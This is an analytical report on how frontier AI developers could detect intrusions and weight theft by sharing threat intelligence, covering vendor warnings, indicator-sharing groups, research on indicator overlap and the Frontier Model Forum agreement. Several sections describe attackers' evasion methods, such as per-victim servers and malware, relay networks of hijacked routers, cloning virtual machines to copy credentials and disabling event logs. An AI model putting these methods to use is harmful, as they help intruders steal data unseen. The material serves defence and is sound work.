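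Analysts also have to decide which intrusions are the work of one attacker, a step they call clustering. Bloomberg Government's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Diplomats in Asia, Google Says* (2025) explains that Google uses the label "UNC" for linked activity that it has not yet placed in another group. Similar methods are not enough to merge two clusters. *Google flags Russian spies abusing real login features* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google tracks three suspected Russian groups separately because their servers and working habits differ, although their tactics overlap. If analysts mistake one attacker for two, they will not search the victims of one half of the campaign for traces found in the other half. Wrongly merging two attackers may lead them to send victims indicators that have nothing to do with their intruder. Google saw no overlap between UNC2814 and Salt Typhoon, so a telephone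 carrier that had searched its network only for Salt Typhoon's traces could have missed UNC2814.

By 18 February 2026 Google had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries and suspected infections in at least 20 more. It formally notified the victims, closed the attackers' accounts and cut off their access to the spreadsheets. Google does not explain how it found the victims, and it may have used more than customers' telemetry. Infected machines wrote their names into spreadsheets on Google's own service, so Google may have been able to identify victims that had never bought its security products. But it apparently learned what the spreadsheets were for only after the alert at one customer, though it had tracked the group since 2017.

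### Whether a warning means a breach

Most warnings about state attackers tell the recipient less than Google told the victims of UNC2814. In *Additional steps to help keep your personal information secure* (2015), Microsoft said it would warn consumers when it had evidence that someone working for a state had targeted their account, whether or not the attacker got in. It did not plan to give details about the attackers or their methods, because the evidence might be sensitive. A recipient can change their password after such a warning but has no indicator to search for.

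Microsoft's *New Nobelium activity* (2021) reported that Nobelium, Microsoft's name at the time for the group behind the SolarWinds campaign, had tried to guess customers' passwords. Most attempts had failed and Microsoft knew of only three breaches, but it was contacting every customer the group had targeted.

Company-wide totals of these warnings are rare and mostly old. By 2019, Microsoft had warned nearly 10,000 customers in a year that a state had targeted or breached them, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft warns thousands that they are victims of state-sponsored hacking*. About 84% of the attacks were on business customers. Google sent about 40,000 warnings to targets of state-backed attackers in 2019, according to Sophos. Neither total shows how many recipients the attackers had breached.

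The more recent figures cover single campaigns or rounds of warnings. TechRepublic's *Apple and Google Alert Users Worldwide After New Spyware Activity Surfaces* reports that Apple sent a batch of warnings in December 2025 without saying how many people received them, though it has now notified users in over 150 countries. Google announced its own round a day later, warning several hundred accounts that they had been targeted with Predator, spyware from the company Intellexa, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These figures count targets, whereas the 53 victims of UNC2814 all had confirmed intrusions. In August 2025, a Google engineer told Bloomberg Government that about two dozen victims of another campaign had downloaded the attackers' malware.

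Vendors have good reason to warn people before proving a breach, because a mail provider, for example, can see a malicious message arrive but may not know what happened on the recipient's computer afterwards. But a warning that a state is interested in a frontier developer would add little to what the developer already knows. To search its logs, the developer would need to know when the attempt took place and which account or address the attacker used.

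### Vendors that share with other vendors

No vendor has every organisation as a customer, so vendors also exchange findings. In 2014, when security companies guarded threat data as a competitive advantage, four rivals (Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec) made a handshake agreement to share it, according to *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* (Whitbey, 2026). Their group became a nonprofit, the Cyber Threat Alliance, in 2017. Daniel, who runs the alliance, writes in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025) that it has about 35 active members. It still recruits companies that see threats other members can't, such as Ikusi, which joined in September and sees threats in Mexico and Latin America (Ikusi, 2026).

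Members have to contribute a certain amount of technical threat intelligence every week through an automated platform. CyberScoop's *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*, by the alliance's chief analyst, Neil Jenkins, explains that only members who contribute can see what the others send. An algorithm scores each submission and rewards speed and context. Submissions also carry the sender's name, so members have to stand by what they share. According to Daniel, the rules forbid personal data, and members may discuss threats but not prices or future products. The alliance relies on the antitrust exemption in the 2015 information-sharing law to determine what members may discuss.

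Jenkins put the volume at more than 3.5 million indicators a month. In 2022, Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies* put it at 350,000 to 400,000 "observables" a day. That would be over ten million a month, though "observable" may be a broader category than "indicator". At that rate, the average member would send about 70,000 a week. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) says that Brown's company, Trinity Cyber, sends several thousand a week, so other members probably send far more.

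These totals do not show how many breaches the exchange has uncovered. Brown thinks indicators become valuable when another team connects them to something it has already observed. The alliance's early sharing may help more with this. Members send each other research 24 to 72 hours before publishing it, and had done so more than 675 times by 2022. This gives a vendor time to search its customers' records before the attackers read the report and abandon their servers.

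Jenkins writes that the alliance actively discourages members from sharing information about victims. A vendor that receives an address can still search its own customers' records for it and warn those with a match, while the first victim stays anonymous. But if three vendors each had one victim of the same spy, they might never notice that all three victims were AI developers unless they told each other the victims' industries.

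Direct competitors can accept this arrangement because, as AVAR's *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* argues, a company's advantage comes mainly from its analysis and actions, and much less from the raw data. Most AI developers should find it even easier to accept, since they do not sell threat data.

### What vendors miss

A vendor receives no telemetry from a machine that cannot run its software. UNC2814 has a history of breaking in through web servers and devices at the edge of a network. In this case the alert came from an ordinary Linux server, and Google still does not know how the group got in. The missing telemetry may also distort vendors' statistics. Microsoft (2025) classified the notifications from its Defender Experts, analysts who look for intruders in customers' telemetry, by how each attack began. Attackers had tricked a user into pasting a malicious command into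 their own computer in 47% of cases, and had exploited a software vulnerability in only 1%. Yet Salt Typhoon entered carriers' routers mostly through known vulnerabilities, and ITPro's *Microsoft issues warning over “opportunistic” cyber criminals targeting big business* reports that Chinese state hackers are using vulnerable internet-facing devices to get in unnoticed.

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) likewise puts attacks purely for espionage at 4%. Some of the gap between espionage and crime must be real, but a spy on a router that nobody monitors may never be counted.

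A developer may run its own software on the computers where it trains models and refuse to install a vendor's, because the vendor's software would slow the work or give one more program access to the weights. Even if the vendor's software is installed, rules written for common office systems may not detect unusual copying of a custom file.

Google might also have missed a theft of weights by the intruders who used GRIDTIDE. The backdoor copied files into the spreadsheet in 45-kilobyte pieces, so a one-terabyte model would have needed about 22 million pieces. The intruders had also set up an encrypted tunnel to an outside server. A thief would more likely have used that tunnel, and Google's spreadsheet records would not have included the transfer.

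Customers can also refuse to be monitored. Daniel notes that the 2015 law lets a company monitor its customers' networks only with their authorisation and written consent. A customer may allow monitoring of its office laptops but not its most sensitive machines, which makes the vendor less likely to detect a breach of those machines.

Some warnings reach nobody who can act on them. In 2024, about six months after Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had broken into its corporate email, it told customers that the hackers had also read messages the customers had exchanged with Microsoft. According to Information Age, the way Microsoft sent these notices probably left some customers uninformed. Office Watch reported that some recipients mistook the email for phishing because its "secure link" led to a domain that did not obviously belong to Microsoft. A developer can avoid this by giving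 each vendor the name and telephone number of someone on its security team in advance.

### When the vendor is also a competitor

Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and also sell security or cloud services to other developers. A developer that wants the broadest information about its attackers may therefore have to buy it from a competitor.

There is a strong case for AI developers to share security logs with a large cloud company, even a competitor. In the UNC2814 campaign, Google had telemetry from inside a victim's network and also ran the spreadsheet service the attackers used to send commands. An independent security company could have found the backdoor, but it could not have closed the attackers' accounts or checked who else was connecting to their spreadsheets. Spies who target AI developers also have good reason to hide on large cloud platforms, because traffic to them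 attracts little attention. A developer that keeps its weights on a competitor's cloud already trusts that company with something far more valuable than security logs.

But the logs can be revealing in other ways. Google's published queries search the full paths of programs and settings files, and the web addresses that programs contact. On a developer's machines, such records could show an unreleased model's name, when a training run began and how many machines it used. A contract can forbid the vendor to pass this to its own AI teams, but the developer would have trouble checking that the vendor complied.

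A vendor that knows a lot about attackers and their victims is also a target. Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's current name for Nobelium, broke into the company's email and read messages belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff. Microsoft (2024) reported that the intruders were at first looking for information about themselves. CSIAC's *ED 24-02*, a copy of a US emergency directive, adds that they entered, or tried to enter, customers' systems using login details those customers had emailed to Microsoft. Any vendor poses this risk to a developer, but one that serves several AI developers would be an especially attractive target.

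The vendor may also have to report its own failures. Office Watch asked why customers should take Microsoft's word for how far the email theft went when the company had an interest in limiting the damage. A vendor that competes with the victim may also be tempted to delay a warning or let news of the breach get out. None of the cases described here involves a vendor using a customer's security records to help its own AI business, but fear of what a competitor could do can be enough to stop a developer's lawyers from signing a contract.

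A developer can use a vendor's findings without giving the vendor its own telemetry. Google, for example, offers its UNC2814 indicators free to registered users, who can search their own logs for them. But without the developer's telemetry, the vendor cannot spot faint signs of an intrusion there that are recognisable only when compared with another customer's records.

It seems better for an outside vendor to monitor a developer's office laptops, email and login systems, and for the developer to monitor the machines that hold the weights. The vendor would then see much less of the developer's research. The Aurora attackers reached source code through the computers of engineers and testers, so the vendor might still notice the break-in that precedes a theft.

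## Why shared indicators lose value when attackers use separate infrastructure for each victim

A vendor's search across its customers finds nothing if the intruder used a different address and a different file for each one. APT10 was exposed partly because its domains had pointed to the same servers. Other groups avoid this mistake by using a different server and a different copy of the malware for each victim, or by using hardly any malware.

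### What each kind of evidence costs to change

David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can recognise and block those indicators. This table lists the easiest to change first.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What the attacker must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The fingerprint of a malicious program | Alter one bit of the file |
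| Internet address | The server that sends commands | Switch to another server or relay |
| Domain name | The name that the malware contacts | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces on the network or machine | A misspelt browser name in web requests | Work out what gave the program away and rebuild it |
| Tools | A backdoor or password cracker | Find or write another program and learn to use it |
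| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Stealing stored logins and reusing them on other machines | Learn a new way of working |

Bianco considered an attacker who has to recover after defenders block something. But a careful attacker can also vary whatever is easy to change between victims from the start. An identical hash is very strong evidence that two victims have the same file, but an attacker can prevent the match by flipping one unused bit. Working habits are much harder to vary, but many unrelated groups share them, so they are weaker evidence of a common intruder. Traces that are harder to change than a hash and more distinctive than working habits, such as the constant marker name in APT10's RedLeaves, are often best for linking victims.

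Defenders tend to use the easy indicators anyway. Soon after Mandiant published a detailed report on a Chinese hacking group, Bianco saw a lot of discussion of the report's long list of domains, but little of an appendix that described the traces of more than 40 of the group's tools.

Much of the effort listed in the table is programmers' time, which AI models that write code should reduce. If an attacker can get a new backdoor for each victim almost as easily as a new domain name, searching for tools seen in other attacks will reveal fewer victims. Searching for attackers' behaviour should remain more useful, because an intruder who wants a particular file still has to find an account that can read it and a way to move it out.

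### Separate tools for every machine

The SolarWinds attackers had to give every victim the same backdoor, because customers all downloaded the same Orion update, but they varied almost everything after that. Once they had chosen a victim, they installed a second program built on Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for imitating hackers. According to Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021), this program had its own file name, folder and settings on each machine, and the attackers also varied the passwords on their archives. No two copies that Microsoft examined used the same command domain. Microsoft concluded that the attackers wanted to keep a victim from finding all of its infected machines, and to keep victims from sharing useful intelligence with each other.

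They also hid the link between the second program and Orion. The backdoor changed a Windows setting so that the next time a common Windows process ran, it would start a script. The script launched the second program and then erased the setting. An investigator who found the second program would see little that led back to Orion. A victim could therefore detect the intruders and report every trace it found without exposing the one component that SolarWinds' customers shared.

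Microsoft published 30 file hashes and ten domains from the second stage. If each machine had its own files and domains, searching for these at another victim would find nothing. But some features repeated across machines. Many of the function names inside the files began with "Tk", which helps anyone who still has a file to examine. The attackers always launched one version of the program, TEARDROP, through the same Windows utility. For riskier steps such as stealing passwords, they started another process without its usual instructions, which rarely happens on an uncompromised machine. A company that records which programs start on its computers could look for this sequence. Windows event logs might not contain it, because the attackers switched off that logging before they began intensive work.

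The spies who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor, whom Google links to China, took similar care. Their victims included law firms, software providers and technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mandiant never saw them use the same command domain or malware sample at more than one victim. The article lists three file hashes, with a warning that a search for them will probably fail. At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away. Until then, even a search for the exact address it was set to contact would have found no traffic.

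### Addresses that belong to somebody else's router

Attackers can send their traffic through hijacked devices instead of buying a server for each victim. NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (April 2026), a joint advisory from agencies in ten countries, explains that most China-linked groups now use large networks of such devices. Most are home and small-office routers, often so old that the manufacturer no longer fixes their flaws. A Chinese security company ran one such network, Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024. Some networks also include rented servers, according to *FLORAHOX Activity*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

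The attacker's traffic enters the network, passes through several devices and leaves from one that is usually in the same region as the victim. The victim's logs show only this last device. The operators keep adding new devices as owners patch or discard the old ones. According to Computer Weekly, Mandiant found in 2024 that an address could last as little as 31 days in such a network, and that the Chinese contractors who run these networks seem to compete on how much of the network they can replace each month. Mandiant calls the result "IOC extinction", meaning that indicators of compromise expire soon after anyone finds them.

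Two victims of the same intruder might rarely see the same address, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the intruder picks one of 200,000 devices at random for each session, and two victims each record 50 different addresses. On average they will have 50 × 50 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0125 addresses in common, so only about one pair in 80 would find a match. If the intruder uses just 5,000 devices that are near both victims, about 40% of pairs would find one. A real intruder may not choose at random, and two frontier developers in the same city would be more likely to find a match than two on different continents. A match is less likely if the intruder visits them in different months, because many of the devices will have changed.

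A match would also be weaker evidence than it used to be. Several groups can share one network, and some networks also have legitimate customers, so two companies that find the same address may have different intruders, or one of them may have none. The NCSC suggests that organisations ask whether they would expect connections from home broadband. The operator of a factory's control system would not, but a company whose engineers work from home would, and a connection through a hijacked router in the right city looks much like one from an engineer's home.

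### Intruders who use the victim's own tools

In the most extreme cases, intruders leave no foreign program on the machines they steal from. The BRICKSTORM intruders stole passwords this way. They used valid credentials to log in to the software that manages a company's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. They cloned a virtual machine that held a password vault or the company's login system, copied what they wanted from the clone's disk and deleted the clone. They never switched it on, so the security software inside it never ran. In a log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the clone existed for less than half an hour.

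In several cases the same intruders logged in to a company's internal code store through the store's normal web page and downloaded repositories as ZIP files. A thief with an engineer's account might download model weights in the same way. The developer would have no malicious file to fingerprint, and the connection might come from another machine on the developer's own network.

### How little the lists of indicators overlap

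Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, measured how often different sources report the same indicator. They collected 47 lists of suspicious internet addresses every hour from December 2017 to July 2018, along with eight lists of file hashes. Some lists were free, and others came from paid services or a closed exchange run by Facebook. They grouped the address lists by type of attack and calculated the share of addresses in each group that appeared in only one list. This share was 73% for scanning, 88% for password guessing, and over 97% for botnets, malware, spam and the exploitation of software flaws.

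The lists also contained mistakes. Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 47 included at least one address that nobody could have reached over the internet at the time, though some spam lists may include these on purpose. They also found addresses of popular websites in 21 of the lists. A company that searches years of old logs for a popular website's address will get many meaningless matches.

Most of these lists record mass attacks, and a spy's servers might never appear in them. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied something closer to espionage. One of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors, which gave the team access to indicators from 2013 to 2018. Such subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The team compared the vendors' indicators for 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track.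 On average, the vendors had only 2.5% of file hashes, 2.8% of addresses and 4.0% of domains in common, even though the team counted generously by treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. The highest figure for any one group was 21%, for its addresses. The order of the three averages fits Bianco's ranking, since domains are the hardest of the three for attackers to change, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence for it.

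These results have two possible explanations. The hacking groups may have used separate servers for each victim, so that two vendors with different customers rarely found the same one. Or each vendor may have seen only a small part of what the groups did. The team's figures for about five months of 2018, covering all the topics the organisation subscribed to, give an idea of how small. The second vendor had 13% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first had 1.3% of the second's. If the two had made their discoveries independently, this would suggest that the second vendor had found about 13% of everything there was to find, and the first about 1.3%. Their discoveries were probably not independent, because vendors have customers in different countries and industries, which lowers the overlap even when each covers its own customers well.

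Under either explanation, a developer that searches its network for one vendor's indicators and finds none learns very little about whether the group is there. Both data sets end before 2020, and Dark Reading's *Chinese ORB Networks Conceal APTs, Make Tracking IoCs Irrelevant* reports that relay networks have spread in China since then, so the overlap in addresses is probably even lower now.

Low overlap is also an argument for sharing, since whatever one organisation sends will usually be new to the recipient. Faster sharing would also help. For the 44 indicators that both vendors eventually listed, whichever vendor was second listed them more than a month after the first, on average.

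### What still matches after the attacker has moved on

An address that attackers have abandoned is still useful for searching old logs, and Bouwman and colleagues point out that speed matters less in this forensic work than in blocking an attack. If the address belongs to a hijacked router, the organisation sharing it has to include the dates when attackers used it, because the router may have been part of their network for only a month. A connection from the router two years earlier would probably be its owner's ordinary browsing.

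Descriptions of a program stay useful for longer than its hash. Yoder and colleagues released rules written in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. One rule matches any Linux program that contains at least eight of several dozen pieces of text from BRICKSTORM's code. The attackers had disguised some copies with a tool that replaces readable names with random letters. Another rule detects these copies by their long random names, together with the code that unscrambles the program's hidden text.

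Some companies ran these rules on their backups and discovered that they had been victims. In several of Mandiant's cases the intruders had already removed the backdoor from the live system, and investigators found it only in a backup. An organisation whose logs have expired can therefore still look for the backdoor, as long as it backs up the machines in question and can search the copies.

Defenders can search for an intruder's behaviour without having a copy of the intruder's program. The management interface of a firewall or similar appliance should contact the internet only to download updates and send crash reports to its manufacturer, so any other outgoing connection is suspicious, whatever the address. Appliances also rarely have a reason to log in to office computers. In one of the logs that Yoder and colleagues publish, the intruder created an administrator account, used it to install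 BRICKSTORM and deleted it within 13 minutes. An intruder can choose a new account name at each victim, but would have to find another method to avoid this pattern. Some of the evidence also lasts, because Windows servers keep one record of logins that often goes back much further than their ordinary event logs.

### More false alarms and more disclosure

Searching for behaviour also finds innocent activity, such as a remote-access appliance that logs in to a Windows server to look up a user, or a scanner that logs in to check for security flaws. Suppose a company searches a year of logs for short-lived administrator accounts and finds 40 innocent cases a month. If each takes half an hour to check, this one pattern will take an analyst 240 hours, or six working weeks. If the first victim reports that the intruder was active there in the first two weeks of May, the company can start with those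 two weeks, which would take about nine hours. But it may then miss the intruder, who could have been active at the two companies at different times.

Many security teams would find even that hard to justify. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, and found that they valued small, well-chosen lists because these saved analysts' time, and worried much less about the attacks they left out. One manager described calling customers at two in the morning about alerts that turned out to be false, which he said happened very often. These preferences make sense for a team that handles alerts all day, but a team trying to find a hidden spy has to accept many more false matches.

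A description of what an attacker did can also reveal which products the victim uses, how it names its accounts, what it records and what it fails to notice, whereas an attacker's address reveals almost nothing about the victim. Mandiant could publish its BRICKSTORM findings because it had investigated several victims and could remove the details specific to any one of them. A victim writing its own report has only one case to draw on, and there are so few frontier developers that the details may identify it.

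### What a report about an intrusion near model weights would need

Suppose a frontier developer discovers that somebody has copied its weights. If it shares only the address that received them, a second developer will probably find no match. It would do better to describe the theft in terms the second developer can apply to its own systems. For example, it might report that the thief used a model-testing program's valid account to read a different twentieth of the model each night from 3 to 22 May and send it to a storage bucket on the same cloud platform. It might add that no machine loaded the model afterwards.

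That final detail would make the search practical. Legitimate programs read weights all the time, but normally to run the model, continue its training or make a backup. The second developer could list every account that had read most of a model over the past year, then remove those whose reading led to one of these. This search could be done even if the thief had used a different account, address and cloud platform to attack the second developer. The developer would need a record of every read, which few of the victims in earlier cases had for their most valuable data.

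The report should also cover how the thief got hold of the account and which machines they entered first, because the thief may have got only that far at the second developer. If the thief used any programs, the first developer should share their hashes and rules that recognise the programs. The report should include the dates each address was in use and whether it belonged to a home router, a rented server or a commercial relay service. The name of the receiving bucket is also worth including, so that the cloud provider can investigate it.

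For each trace, the first developer should say what kind of log contained it and how many innocent matches it had in the developer's own records, so that the second can start with the traces that produce the fewest false alarms. The first developer should also list the periods and machines for which it had no logs. Otherwise the second may conclude that the thief was never active there and leave the equivalent machines out of its search. The first developer can write "a twentieth of the model each night" instead of giving a number of gigabytes, which describes the pattern equally well without revealing the model's size.

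## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and other channels for AI developers

Frontier developers already have a private channel for sending such a report to competitors. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about threats to frontier AI. The agreement, as publicly described, allows a member to warn the others about an intrusion, but no public text requires it to.

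### What members may share and how they may use it

The agreement is voluntary and only for members. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers defining what they could share. The information has to fit one of three categories. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The third is threats, which covers unauthorised access to frontier models and manipulation of them, and so includes intrusions. The Forum's examples of threat information include possible attackers, their routes of attack and cyber-threat indicators.

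A theft of weights plainly qualifies. So does a failed theft, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 defines threats as attempts. It is less clear whether the agreement covers an intruder who never gets near the weights. Suppose a spy uses a stolen password to take over an engineer's laptop, and the developer removes the spy within a day. The spy may have wanted the weights, or only the company's emails. The agreement is for threats "unique to frontier AI", and password theft is not unique to frontier AI. The developer's lawyers could therefore decide that the incident falls outside the agreement, even though its traces might be all that another developer needs to find a worse breach.

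The Forum also limits what recipients may do with the information. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. Four directly concern intrusions: detecting threats, preparing for incidents, monitoring for unauthorised access, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. The other five are safer model development, evaluations, safeguards, safety research and internal guidance. A member could reasonably search its old logs for a shared address as part of detection or monitoring, although the wording is about improving detection systems and does not mention past breaches.

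If OpenAI sent an attacker's address to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, each could search for it in its cloud customers' records as well as its own. None of the agreement's nine permitted uses clearly covers searching customers' records. If the agreement forbids it, the members with access to the most records can't search most of them. If the agreement allows it, they might discover a breach at a company outside the Forum, and would need to know whether they could tell that company.

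### What the Forum has reported

In its February 2026 update, the Forum said that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models and systems safer. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

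Neither document gives the number of items shared or of members that contributed, and neither describes any intrusion. The most specific exchanges are briefings, mentioned in the 2025 announcement, on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat-intelligence reports. Such briefings can help a developer stop people from misusing its models but would rarely help it find an intruder in its own network.

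The Forum has good reason to be discreet, since even an anonymous account of a breach among six members could identify the victim. But it would reveal little by publishing how many indicators members had sent each other and how many members had searched for them. The Cyber Threat Alliance already publishes the volume of indicators its members exchange.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, says it is unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The institute cites only the 2025 announcement, but the later documents also leave unclear how the agreement applies to intrusions in practice.

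The institute also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not an FMF member, systematically shares incident data with others in the industry. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and it was still working on this in May. A spy who attacks both xAI and a member may therefore leave matching traces at two companies that have no agreed way to compare them.

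### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that depends on trust and mostly concerns future risks. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of a particular event, which the law usually requires. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. If a developer finds a spy in its network, its own staff lead the response, and it may have to report the intrusion to a regulator. Telling another developer which address the spy used would be information sharing.

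The search for a second victim fits this definition of sharing poorly, because it starts from a particular event and looks at the past. It is also missing from the brief's account of incident response, which lists lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies as possible outside help, but not other developers, whose logs may contain the same traces. The brief does not rule out asking them. But a company that planned its response from this account might finish investigating its own breach before it considered whether others had been breached, and by then their logs might have expired.

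The distinction helps in one respect, because the Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other events too minor for a formal report. Such events can matter a great deal for matching. In the made-up example of firms A and B, B found its breach through a four-minute connection from a test machine, which would be too minor to report to a regulator.

The Forum also advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would then share less. This is a strong argument. Suppose a law started a reporting deadline whenever a company received evidence of a possible breach. If one developer sent five competitors a note about a suspicious address, the deadline would start for all five before any of them had searched for the address, and their lawyers would soon ask the sender to stop. Some of the service contracts in Operation Cloud Hopper discouraged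 searching in a similar way.

The argument is much weaker once a search has found something. If a competitor's note leads a developer to discover that someone has copied its weights, the developer should still make any report that it would otherwise have to make. The Forum does not ask for an exemption from such reports, but its members would have to make them, so they have an interest in reading the advice broadly. In the Salt Typhoon case, the government got a court order for the attackers' server, which it cannot do if it never hears of the match.

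Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also keep the documentation for at least five years. The summary mentions no duty to tell other developers, so an authority that received two similar reports would have to notice the resemblance itself. The Frontier Model Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides of the same title as the brief (2026), prepared for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST.

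### No published duty to search or to answer

The Frontier Model Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three documents: the March 2025 announcement, the February 2026 update and the May 2026 brief. None of them requires a member to tell the others about an intrusion, search its logs when another member asks, or answer within a set time. The Forum's executive director described the arrangement to a congressional subcommittee as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

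A deadline would matter because a recipient's logs may expire while its lawyers consider the request. A duty to answer would also matter, because silence could mean that a member searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never searched.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the members have rules for this. The Forum has described the agreement but does not appear to have published its text, which may contain duties or deadlines that the descriptions leave out. Outsiders also cannot tell whether any member has ever sent the others an indicator from an intrusion into its own network and, if so, whether the recipients searched for it and found a match. The lack of a public success is weak evidence that the agreement doesn't work, since a member that discovered a breach this way would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

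Members may also cooperate well without being required to, as T-Mobile did with other carriers. But voluntary sharing is least reliable when a company fears what a search will find, which is also when another company's evidence would be most useful. Outside lawyers reportedly told two telecoms providers not to look for Salt Typhoon. The Forum's public documents contain no minimum contribution requirement like the Cyber Threat Alliance's. A weekly quota would make little sense for six companies that may go months without an intrusion worth describing, but a duty to search and reply would require little work in those months.

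### Other channels, existing and proposed

Several other bodies and proposals could carry warnings between AI developers, though most have another main purpose.

| Channel | Who takes part, or would | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | AI companies, government and operators of critical infrastructure | Threats to and from AI | Planned since July 2025, with no known launch date |
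| Gold Eagle | US agencies, AI and security companies, operators of critical infrastructure | Flaws in software | Running since July 2026 |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Companies that build or use AI | Security incidents and near misses, especially with AI agents | Draft published in August 2026 |
| AI threat fusion centre | Government and frontier developers | Dangerous misuse of AI | Proposal of July 2026 |
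| Designation as critical infrastructure | The whole US AI sector | Protection of models, weights, chips and data centres | Proposal of August 2026 |

Gold Eagle is the only one of these known to be operating, and it deals with software flaws. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes protecting American intellectual property from theft among its general aims, but it gives Gold Eagle a narrower task. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks the findings and helps distribute fixes. The clearinghouse was needed because AI models had begun to find vulnerabilities faster than people could deal with them.

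Companies can send their findings to Gold Eagle through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. A senior official told The Record that the 2015 information-sharing law makes the clearinghouse possible, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the law is close to expiring, in mid-November. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that Gold Eagle includes leading AI developers. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reports that the White House declined to name the participating companies. SC Media expects Anthropic to be one of them, and reports that the company has promised federal officials early access to its threat-intelligence reports.

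A flaw report describes how someone could break in, but not whether anyone has. A telephone carrier could have repaired every flaw that Salt Typhoon used without learning that the intruders were already inside. A flaw report would help uncover a breach only if it also described how attackers had used the flaw and what traces they had left. Mondaq's legal analysis *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through the usual channels.

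Gold Eagle could give spies a new target. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers would find a central store of unfixed flaws very attractive. She also doubted that the team behind the platform had enough analysts, and thought reports might wait weeks or months. A short delay matters less for a flaw that nobody has exploited than for evidence of an intrusion, which may disappear before anyone examines it.

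### Channels that could carry evidence of intrusions

The AI-ISAC would resemble the sharing centres of other industries more closely. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Cyber Director's office to set it up. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. Under the plan, it would share information about AI-security threats across critical infrastructure. The article's examples are phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models, which mostly concern attacks that use AI or exploit weaknesses in it. AI companies could presumably also use the centre to exchange evidence of attempted thefts, but nobody has published its rules.

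Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in February 2026 that a draft memo was still passing through the government and that he knew of no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), officials did not want to duplicate private groups' existing work. In July, the newest story on CyberScoop's AI-ISAC page was still its report on Andersen's remarks. The White House has since focused on other initiatives. It launched Gold Eagle and created an AI task force, and in September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

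Some in the industry would prefer to use existing bodies rather than create a new centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for this, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. IT-ISAC and Meserole both speak for existing bodies, so their view is unsurprising, but the telephone carriers' experience partly supports it. The carriers shared what they knew about Salt Typhoon more than a year before they founded their own ISAC. Meserole also said that many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government. An office that heard from several developers could notice a trace they had in common, even if the developers never spoke to each other. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share, and on when the public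 could obtain information that companies had given to an agency.

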